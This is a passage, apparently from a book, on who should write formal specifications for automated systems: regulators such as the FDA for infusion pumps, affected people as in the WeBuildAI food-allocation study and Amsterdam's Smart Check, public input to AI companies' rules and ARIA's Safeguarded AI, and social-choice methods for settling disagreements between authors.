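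### The FDA's rules for pain pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took part in a project in which researchers formalised its own requirements for pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief by pressing a button. Masci, Curzon and colleagues (2013), in *Verification of interactive software for medical devices*, explain why the FDA was interested. More than 5,000 new devices a year needed its ordinary type of clearance, and each application typically ran to tens of thousands of pages. Reviewers had 90 days and worked only from the documents.

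The FDA had released a draft list of 97 safety requirements for such pumps. Almost half had to do with the user interface, and Masci and colleagues translated a selection of these into logic. One requirement reads: "Clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump shall require confirmation." That sounds clear, but it has at least two readings:

- clear ∧ reset → confirm
- clear ∨ reset → confirm

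Under the first reading, someone could clear the settings with one careless press, as long as the pump wasn't also being reset. The researchers asked the FDA, which confirmed that it meant the second reading. It was still unclear, among other things, whether resetting the pump also counts as changing its settings, which under another requirement takes at least two steps.

A third requirement is that the pump issue an alert when someone has paused it for more than t minutes. Masci and colleagues left open whether "more than" includes exactly t, because they thought a formalisation shouldn't add constraints that the regulator hadn't written. The value of t matters more to the patient, and a nurse would know better than a logician what it should be. If t is too long, the patient can lie in pain next to a pump that someone forgot to restart. If it is too short, the nurses will hear so many alerts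 that they may start to ignore them.

The researchers then used PVS, a proof tool, to check a commercial pump's interface against the formalised requirements. They reconstructed a model of the interface from the pump's behaviour and documents such as its manual, and checked this model, so it belongs to the trusted base. If they missed a combination of buttons, no proof would cover it. In a later case study, Masci et al. analysed a real pump's C++ interface software and found several design problems, many of which could have had severe consequences. Between 2005 and 2009, manufacturers recalled 87 models of infusion pump in the US, and poor design for human users was among the main causes.

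The project's requirements were never binding. FDA's *Infusion pump software safety research* describes them as reference specifications and invites researchers and developers to refine and extend them. Manufacturers could therefore ignore them, but anyone could also point out an error, such as a misused "and", without waiting for a legislature to act.

### What public authority adds and what it costs

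The best reason to involve a regulator is that somebody has to accept risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them, such as a pedestrian who has no contract with the company whose car is approaching. Parliament has a claim to act for her that a carmaker lacks, but that claim weakens as the rules become more precise. British MPs will vote on whether vehicles should adapt to the weather, but no vote is planned on how hard to assume the car in front might brake.

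Common rules also make some proofs more useful. The RSS guarantee against hitting the car in front, for example, depends on how hard that car brakes, so it helps if all manufacturers work with the same braking limits. The drawback is that a mistake in a common rule affects every manufacturer that uses it, not just one. Regulation 157's model of a careful driver is a benchmark for every manufacturer that seeks approval under it, so if the model reacted too slowly, all of their cars could be affected.

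A regulator can enforce its rules, which few domain experts can. Under the British Act, the minister must report each year on how self-driving vehicles perform, and officials can demand data and impose sanctions. But these powers are hard to use when the duty is vague. A company accused of breaking the rule "behave in a predictable manner" can argue about every word, and would have much less to argue about if the rule specified a distance of 84 metres.

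Precise rules take time, and regulators are slow even with vague ones. The Law Commissions reported in January 2022, and almost five years later Britain has ten draft principles. Developers can revise a specification far faster, as in the liblzma project. Some of the slowness is useful because it stops a company from loosening a rule the week before a launch, but it does harm when a number that everyone knows is wrong stays in force.

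Regulators also depend on the companies they regulate for knowledge, which can lead to capture, where a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. The usual cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX, because US regulators had delegated much of its certification to Boeing. The evidence on automated driving is more ambiguous. The British government chose careful and competent driving as its standard and accepted the industry's argument that a higher one can't be measured, although the standard it chose has much the same problem. It may still have been right about the harm delay would cause.

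A regulator can keep control of the important choices without writing the formulas. It could set the few numbers, such as B, that trade one group's safety against another's convenience, and require companies to publish how they translated the rest into formulas. It would also need someone to answer engineers' questions about the wording, such as whether an "and" means "or".

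## When the people affected write it

Parliament has a claim to act for the pedestrian at the crossing, but nobody has to ask her anything. Mrs Ahmed is in a similar position, because the analyst learned what residents want from her nurse. One reason to ask the people affected directly is that they know things nobody else does, which is a reason to listen to them. Another is that they bear the consequences, which is a reason to give them some power. A project can easily do one without the other.

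### From consultation to veto

Take the care-home robot's calling rule, which gives it 30 seconds to call a nurse after a fall unless the resident declines help. The manager could ask residents what they think of this rule and then decide alone, which is consultation. Residents could have a vote on a parameter, for instance on whether the 30 seconds should be 15 or 60. They could write a clause of their own, such as "The robot does not enter the bathroom unless someone has called out", which the analyst would add to the specification:

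- G (enters_bathroom → called_out)

Or they could hold a veto, so that nobody switches the robot on until they agree.

These don't quite fit a ranking from weakest to strongest. A vote on the 30 seconds gives residents full control over one number but no say in whether there should be a robot. With only a veto, they can't add the bathroom rule, but they can refuse the robot until somebody else adds it. Consultation may change a great deal or nothing, and the manager still writes the specification either way. Supplying a system with data is different from all of these, since a family that ranks schools for San Francisco's assignment system isn't writing the system's rules.

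In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) propose a similar scale of "democracy levels" for organisations that develop AI. Some laws give the people affected a veto, though vetoes are rarer than consultations. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) describe a 2013 Indian law under which 80% of affected families must consent before the state acquires land for a private company. An equivalent rule for the benefits tool would require most claimants to agree before the agency could use it.

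### Whether involving users makes software better

Participatory design began in Scandinavia as a way to give workers a say in their jobs and workplaces, and software developers later adopted it. The broadest evidence on whether it helps is a 2015 systematic review by Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi. They found 87 empirical studies, from 1980 to 2012, of how user involvement relates to a system's success. Involvement contributed to success in 52 studies and did harm in 12, and the result was unclear in the other 23.

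That is mildly encouraging, but counting studies gives a survey of hundreds of projects the same weight as a single case study, and successful projects may be more willing to let researchers in. The studies also covered many kinds of involvement, from answering questions to sharing in decisions, so they don't correspond to any one of the four powers. Bano and Zowghi looked for evidence that the degree of involvement matters and found too little to tell.

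The users in such studies are also often employees who will operate the system. For the benefits tool, the user is the caseworker. The claimant never uses the software, and her interests may conflict with the caseworker's. A review of user involvement therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if claimants wrote the specification.

### A food charity's allocation rule

A more direct test took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. Sending food to a nearby organisation saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in richer areas, so always choosing the nearest one would leave poorer areas with less. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved build a rule for allocating donations, and reported the work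 in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

Three staff members took part, along with people from eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together). Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions of the form "Which of these two organisations should get the donation?" The organisations differed in eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood, the number of people served and the weeks since the last donation. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. If x lists an organisation's factors and β lists the participant's weights, the organisation's score is

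μ(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈.

Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, then chose whether those rules or the model estimated from their answers represented them better. Ten chose the estimated model, and five chose their own rules.

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. Under the Borda rule, the first of m recipients gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. The software adds up the points and shows the top twelve recipients to a member of staff, who makes the final choice.

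The participants chose to weight their votes unequally, and all but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. *WeBuildAI* reports that on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three staff members took part, each had about five times as much weight as someone from a recipient organisation, and eight times as much as a donor.

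So participants had a vote on parameters, including those of the vote itself, but did not write clauses. Researchers had picked the eight factors, drawing them from earlier interviews with people involved in the service. No group had a veto, and the people who eat the food had none of the four powers. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know where the food comes from, and that for privacy reasons the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations, which included an animal shelter, spoke for them instead, much as the nurse spoke for Mrs Ahmed.

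The researchers then ran the rule on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with what staff had actually done.

| | Staff | Participants' rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipient organisations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 is one taking all) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% | |
| Median poverty rate of the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | |
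| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | |

In a simulation where no recipient could turn down a delivery, the rule spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. The simulation doesn't show how much of this improvement came from participation. The old pattern was uneven partly because busy staff tended to remember organisations they had recently given to, and any algorithm that considered every recipient would have helped with that. Even picking recipients at random spread donations more evenly than staff did. The researchers didn't compare the rule with one whose weights the developers had chosen alone, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of participation.

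The evidence that participants contributed knowledge is more convincing. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied a lot, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing mainly from the people who complained. A developer who had interviewed only the staff would have built their false assumption about volunteers into the rule. Staff also discovered that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations.

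Participants said the process made them trust the rule and the charity more. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers who built it. His reasoning is understandable, but it is evidence more about the researchers than about the rule.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The food charity's participants mostly shared its aims, but Amsterdam's welfare department had to deal with people who rejected the whole project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, an algorithm that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors.

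In the autumn of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefits recipients, advocates and others who represent them. In response to the council's objections, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had no veto, and the city continued the experiment.

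Officials put their effort into making the model fair, and for that they had to choose a definition. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
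| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the second row as its test because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with about 40% of the non-Dutch. If the model had met the city's test perfectly, wrongly flagging 14% of each group, it would still have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35% of the non-Dutch. An honest applicant without a Dutch passport might reasonably have preferred the third row, which describes her own risk. City officials chose the specification when they chose between these rows.

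They then reweighted the model's training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But when the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out the right ones. In November 2023 the politician responsible for social affairs ended the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

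The city relied on statistical tests, and neither account mentions a formal proof. A proof that the model met the chosen test on the earlier applications would not have covered the new ones.

A council veto in March 2022 would have spared some people a pointless investigation, but it wouldn't have fixed the process they already faced, so it doesn't follow that the council should have had one. The city also measured its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When the city dropped the algorithm, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. One of the data scientists complained that people talked as if this were not also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always pointed this out.

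Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted the city to work instead on benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and on claimants' duty to document every change in their circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. None of the four powers would let a claimant ask for a different tool, even one who could vote on every threshold in Smart Check and write half its clauses.

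### Public input to AI companies' rules

Some AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates and statements that lacked support across opinion groups, reworded the rest into a "constitution", and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the constitution's content overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, gave ordinary people more say than participants had in Pittsburgh or Amsterdam because they could draft clauses, but Anthropic decided what to do with the result. It later added a principle on disability rights from this work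 to the constitution for Claude 3, one of its commercial models.

OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, consulted people but gave them less direct control. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

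Neither company has formally verified that its models follow these rules. The rules are in ordinary language, developers use them in training, and tests measure how often a model follows them. Writing "be respectful" as a formula would be hard, and even Ammann doesn't consider formal guarantees promising for chatbots. Ovadya and colleagues call Collective Constitutional AI and similar forums run by Meta initial steps towards democratic control of AI. These projects cover only the part of the work towards a formal guarantee that comes before anyone writes a formula.

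### ARIA's attempt to join deliberation to proof

The British agency ARIA set out to cover the rest as well. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), a revision of ARIA's programme plan, moved the social-science work into the part of the programme that builds tools for writing world models and specifications. ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million for this work, to be shared among two to six teams for up to 18 months. It asked for ways for diverse groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk, and cited the Pittsburgh food study as an example to build on.

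One idea in the call shows how a deliberation could end in a formula. A societal risk curve, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use, states how often people will accept an accident that kills N or more. Call this frequency F(N). The specification would then require, for every N, that

expected accidents per year with at least N deaths ≤ F(N).

Suppose a panel accepts one fatal accident in a hundred years, so that F(1) = 0.01. It must still decide how quickly F should fall as N grows. If F(N) = 0.01/N, an accident that kills 100 people is allowed once in 10,000 years. If F(N) = 0.01/N², it is allowed only once in a million years. Under the first curve, one accident with 100 deaths counts much like 100 accidents with one death each, while the second curve suits people who especially dread disasters. People with no mathematical training can discuss which they prefer, and their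 answer sets an exponent that a proof could use.

ARIA funded six teams, which it introduces on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The project that most closely matches the call is "Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure", led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation. Another team works on aggregating people's safety preferences, and the other four work on topics such as AI that follows the law and the governance of AI companies.

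The programme changed course in November 2025. Its director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was no longer much point in paying a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA would instead expand its toolkit for proofs, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The announcement doesn't mention deliberation.

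The work on deliberation survived the change. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis written in May 2026, Ammann, by then programme director, still asks how to make specifications legitimate in the eyes of those they affect. Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard is attractive but hard to apply. A vote shows whether people endorse a clause, but somebody has to judge what they *would* endorse on reflection, and that person may end up writing the specification.

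The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, where deliberation probably matters least because nearly everyone agrees that a firewall should keep attackers out. Deliberation would be more useful for the electrical grid, which Ammann lists among later applications, because someone has to decide whose power goes off first in a shortage.

No results from the deliberative work appear to be public yet. The thesis reports none, and *Adoption*, a page on the AI & Democracy Foundation's work, says only that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. If the teams started in spring 2025, as the call's timetable implied, the 18 months ended in autumn 2026, so findings may follow soon. The programme runs until the end of 2027. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed specifying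 behaviour for multiple stakeholders as a subject for research.

### How far anyone has got

No published study seems to have taken affected people's input as far as a machine-checked proof about a system. The food charity's rule came closest to a form that would allow such a proof. Under its short specification, a program ranks the recipients by each model's score, adds up the weighted points, and lists the top twelve. Proving that a program does this should take little work with current AI models.

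Such a proof would certify that the software counts the models' votes correctly, but not that the models vote as the people would. *WeBuildAI* reports that when participants answered 50 new questions, the models estimated from their earlier answers agreed with them between 56% and 94% of the time. The lowest rate was for a volunteer whose handwritten rule agreed with them 80% of the time.

In most other projects, deliberation produces something further from a formula. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) describes a process in which participants judge whether an AI system constrains or enables people's freedom in areas such as health and work. The process is meant to produce a log of arguments instead of numbers. That may be more useful to a minister choosing a policy, since it preserves the reasons. But a proof needs a number, and whoever reads the log and picks one writes part of the specification.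 The analyst could limit this by presenting the formula to the participants as stories, as with the nurse, and asking whether they accept what happens in each.

### Objections to participation

An agency that has already made up its mind can hold meetings, change a variable or two, and call the result co-designed. Amsterdam's project manager thought the Participation Council would never have approved Smart Check because there was too much emotion in the group. The meetings did get some doubtful variables removed from the model, but officials were asking how the city should do this, while the council was answering whether it should do it at all. An agency can avoid some of this confusion by announcing beforehand which decisions are open and what will happen if people say no. The people consulted still won't have a veto, but they will know that.

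Another complaint is that the participants don't resemble the people they stand for. In Pittsburgh all but one were white, and of the 16 who answered a survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, attribute it to relying on volunteers, and planned to recruit more people from minorities. Drawing names by lottery helps, but a small panel can still leave out minorities. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of its members, compared with 0.6% for a panel of 100. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools that summarise what people write could extend deliberation well beyond the tens or hundreds who fit on a panel. But if a robot is most dangerous to residents with dementia, even a large panel that mirrors the whole population will hardly include them, and the organisers should seek them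 out, although this makes the panel less representative.

People also change their minds, or give different answers depending on how they are asked. One member of the food charity's staff favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a scoring rule, but travel time when she compared pairs of organisations, because the comparisons made her think about getting through the day. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons. A volunteer noticed while writing a rule that he or she had treated large and small organisations inconsistently, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Critics can fairly ask which of these answers belongs in the specification. Perhaps people had no real preference until they had thought about it. It therefore makes sense to show people their inconsistencies before fixing a number, as the researchers did, and to let them revise it later. This instability is a weak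 reason to leave the decision to developers or experts, because their preferences are presumably no more stable, and even the charity's staff, who made these decisions every day, disagreed with each other.

The burden on participants is harder to address. The Pittsburgh study took four or five sessions, most about an hour long, and paid $10 an hour. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. Someone applying for welfare while looking after three children has less time than most, and a dozen systems may affect her. Better pay would help, as would asking people only about what they can judge. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility, but usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical fault. Similarly, claimants shouldn't have to read temporal logic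 to say how long they can manage without a payment.

A more radical answer is to have software take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate with each other when those people can't. This would save a great deal of time, and the food charity's voting models were a simple version of the same idea. But an agent can only work from what its person has already told it or what it guesses. If a claimant discovers in March that a new form requires a document her landlord won't provide, her agent won't know unless she tells it. And if she has stopped attending because the agent goes for her, nobody writing the specification will hear about the problem.

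## Settling disagreements between authors

Suppose the care home's robot calls a nurse after a resident falls, but first waits in case the resident declines help. The home brings together fifteen people to decide how long the robot should wait. Five relatives want 15 seconds and two nurses want 30. Eight residents want 60, because they hate being fussed over and some of them take a while to answer.

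Some disagreements like this don't need a joint decision. The robot could have a different setting in each room, chosen by whoever sleeps there. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest something similar for AI systems in general. They also warn that separate systems can conflict and that a national government may need a single one.

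Other disagreements are about facts, such as how often silence after a fall means a serious injury. The home's accident records are a better guide to this domain assumption than a vote, but a vote can help if there are no records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that if 15 people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. If they all got their opinion from the same leaflet, the majority is no more likely to be right than any one of them.

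That leaves disagreements about what people want. Suppose the robot can have only one setting.

### Every demand, the strictest demand, or the median

The care home could simply put everyone's demands into the specification. The relatives want a call or a refusal within 15 seconds, and the residents want no call in the first 60:

- G (fall → F≤15 (call ∨ declines))
- G (fall → G≤60 ¬call)

If Mrs Ahmed falls and says nothing, no robot can obey both demands. The tools that check care-robot rules for conflicts would find this one immediately. Adopting every demand works only if the demands are compatible, and it favours anyone who would rather have no robot, since one impossible demand is enough to block it.

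Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study decisions in which a single refusal blocks an AI system. They allow mixtures, such as sending 90% of requests to one model and 10% to a more cautious one. In one of their examples, each of three options falls below somebody's minimum standard, but a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% satisfies all three people. In another, two people each need their own option at least 60% of the time, so no mixture satisfies both. Their method requires people only to say whether they would accept a given mixture, and it ends with either a mixture that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. Such a proof is useful because people can then look for new options instead of arguing about the old ones. But a mixture meets people's standards only on average. If the robot waits 15 seconds on some nights and 60 on others,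 the average does not shorten the wait for a resident who breaks her hip on a 60-second night.

When all the demands are limits on the same quantity, adopting them all means adopting the strictest. People then have to agree on which direction is strict, since a wait of 15 seconds is stricter than a wait of 60 if the concern is injuries but more lenient if the concern is intrusion. They also need a common scale, which AI companies, for example, don't have. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ in scope, detail and which risks they address, so it is often impossible to tell which company's threshold is strictest. Even with a common scale, the most cautious person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more extreme in a larger group.

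The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, here the eighth of fifteen, which is 60 seconds. The median suits options that lie along a line, when people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that under these conditions, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote.

The median is also hard to manipulate. If the group used the average instead, which is 41 seconds, the relatives could lower it to about 36 by writing 1 instead of 15. The median would stay at 60 whatever they wrote. Conitzer and colleagues point out that nobody can move the median closer to their own view by misreporting that view. However, the median ignores how far away the minority is and how good their reasons are. Seven of the fifteen people wanted a shorter wait, and the median would still be 60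 if all seven had wanted five seconds.

### Ranking the rules by priority

Authors who disagree can keep all their demands and agree on which gives way when they conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. In the paper, a rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a demand, where zero means full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. If the order ranks every rule above or below every other, the software compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ and picks the outcome that violates it less.

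In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double line into an empty lane.

| | Violates "do not collide" | Violates "do not cross the double line" |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 |

The collision rule ranks higher, so the car swerves. If the specification had simply required both rules, no action would have satisfied it.

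Censi and colleagues then put an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, so that the car will hit something either way. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those for which it isn't. The car now stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This order protects the company from liability but could harm other people, because under a strict ranking even a slight collision for which the car is at fault outweighs a severe one for which it isn't. If the obstacle were a person who had stepped into the road, the car would hit them to avoid scraping the oncoming vehicle, unless a rule about harm to people ranked higher.

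Ranking rules by priority favours the author whose rule is at the top. Lower rules only break ties, and exact ties will be rare if the top rule measures something like expected harm to many decimal places. Authors can make ties more common by counting any harm below some level as zero, but then they have to agree on the level.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. In another example, the car can squeeze past an obstacle or leave its lane to give the obstacle more room, and the rulebook allows either. Censi and colleagues think that priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate, and that developers should settle whatever is still open. They prove that developers can rank unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any strict preference between outcomes that the original rulebook implied. A regulator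 could therefore set the top priorities and leave the rest to the company, knowing that the company can't undo the regulator's choices, although the company's own choices would still matter a good deal if, for example, the obstacle is a cyclist.

### Bargains and vetoes

People who care about different things can trade concessions. The relatives might accept a 60-second wait if the residents dropped their rule that keeps the robot out of the bathroom. A bargain can leave both sides better off than a vote on each clause, because it reflects how much each clause matters to them. But it only works if both sides can negotiate, and it favours those who would lose least if the talks failed.

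John Nash's bargaining theory of 1950 shows how much this matters. Nash's solution is the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compared with what happens if they don't agree. Suppose that without an agreement there is no robot, that every second matters equally to both sides, and that the relatives consider having no robot as bad as a 60-second wait. If the residents consider it as bad as a 15-second wait, the solution is the value of t that maximises

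(60 − t)(t − 15),

which is 37.5 seconds. If they consider it only as bad as a 30-second wait, the 15 becomes 30 and the solution is 45 seconds. The residents get a longer wait because they mind less if the talks fail. A company that can go on selling its existing product has the same advantage over people who want the product changed. Bargains can also be at the expense of anyone who isn't there, such as residents too ill to come.

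A veto lets one party insist on the fallback, so it favours the party that likes the fallback best. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that enforce rules about their own use. If every major approver can veto changes to the rules, one state could halt the whole industry. This could be an advantage, since AI development would then need everyone's consent. Alternatively, states could have no veto, but those that object could fall back on a more restrictive set of baseline rules. However, major states would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

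In the care home, letting a resident veto the robot in her own bedroom has very little effect on the others, but letting her veto the whole system could leave a neighbour who falls at night lying on the floor until morning.

### Two clauses that pass and a specification that fails

If none of this produces an agreement, people usually vote. Majority rule has a strong justification for a single yes-or-no question, but a specification has more than one clause. The justification is Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both answers alike, and always breaks a tie in favour of an answer that gains a vote.

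Suppose the nurses, the relatives and the residents each get one vote on a calling rule and one on the bathroom rule. The relatives oppose the bathroom rule because a bathroom is a dangerous place to fall. The residents oppose the calling rule because they think the robot will call too often. Each group will accept a specification only if it agrees with every clause.

| | Calling rule | Bathroom rule | Specification with both |
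|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Relatives | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Residents | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Each clause passes by two votes to one, but two of the three groups reject the resulting specification. More clauses make this worse. If a specification has ten clauses, each with 90% support, every voter could object to one of them and so reject the whole.

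The pattern is familiar from courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the example of three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. A majority answers yes to each question, but only one judge answers yes to both and so finds the defendant liable. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the two questions separately but wins if it votes directly on liability.

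List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of judgments from each person, treat everyone equally, and decide every statement by the same rule, using only people's judgments on that statement. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent result when the statements are logically connected, as two clauses and their combination are. The group therefore has to compromise. It can vote clause by clause and accept a specification that most people reject, vote only on whole specifications, or overrule the majority on one clause. Whoever picks among these options may also be deciding which specification the group adopts.

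### Three specifications and no winner

Voting on whole specifications may not settle a disagreement, because each specification can lose to another by a majority. Suppose three specifications have the robot detect falls by camera, wristband or microphone. The nurses rank the camera first because it shows them what happened, and the microphone last because televisions set it off. The relatives rank the wristband first because it works everywhere, and the camera last because it won't be in the bathroom. The residents rank the microphone first because it can't see them, and the wristband last because they don't want to wear anything in bed. Two of the three groups then prefer the camera to the wristband, two prefer the wristband to the microphone, and two prefer the microphone to the camera.

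| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Camera | Wristband | Microphone |
| Relatives | Wristband | Microphone | Camera |
| Residents | Microphone | Camera | Wristband |

The camera beats the wristband by two votes to one, the wristband beats the microphone, and the microphone beats the camera. Whichever specification wins, two of the three groups prefer the same alternative. If the manager holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the manager can choose the result by setting the order.

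With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, the share rises with more voters and more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids the problem entirely. With more than two options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

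- It works for any rankings people might have.
- It produces a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting breaks only the condition about cycles.

The two examples are closely related, because "the camera is better than the wristband" can be treated as a statement to accept or reject, like a clause. A ranking without cycles is then a consistent set of such statements. Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2017) describes how Franz Dietrich and Christian List used this idea to derive Arrow's theorem from the theory that grew out of List and Pettit's result.

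Arrow's conditions also explain why some of the other methods work. The median avoids cycles because it only has to handle rankings that fit along a line, rather than every possible ranking. The three kinds of detector don't fit along a line. Rulebooks avoid cycles by allowing a dictator in Arrow's sense. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that principles can take the place of voters, and if rules are treated as voters, the top rule in a strict ranking is the dictator.

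### What social choice research offers

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences or judgments, can't remove these limits, but it can show authors what they are giving up. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it because developers already combine people's conflicting feedback when they train models, often without saying how.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
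|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under the Borda rule, which the Pittsburgh food charity used. A wins if the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes transfer to those voters' next choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest majority victory in the cycle. All three methods are respectable, so an author who picks the method after seeing the votes can decide which option wins.

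The way options are listed can also affect the result of a vote. Conitzer and colleagues imagine that 52% of a group of diners prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. Near-duplicates are common when the options are slightly different wordings of a clause, and some voting rules are much less affected by them than others.

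*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to every stage of development, from the choice of training data to the objective. The earliest decision on its list is whether to build the system at all, which was the real dispute over Amsterdam's Smart Check.

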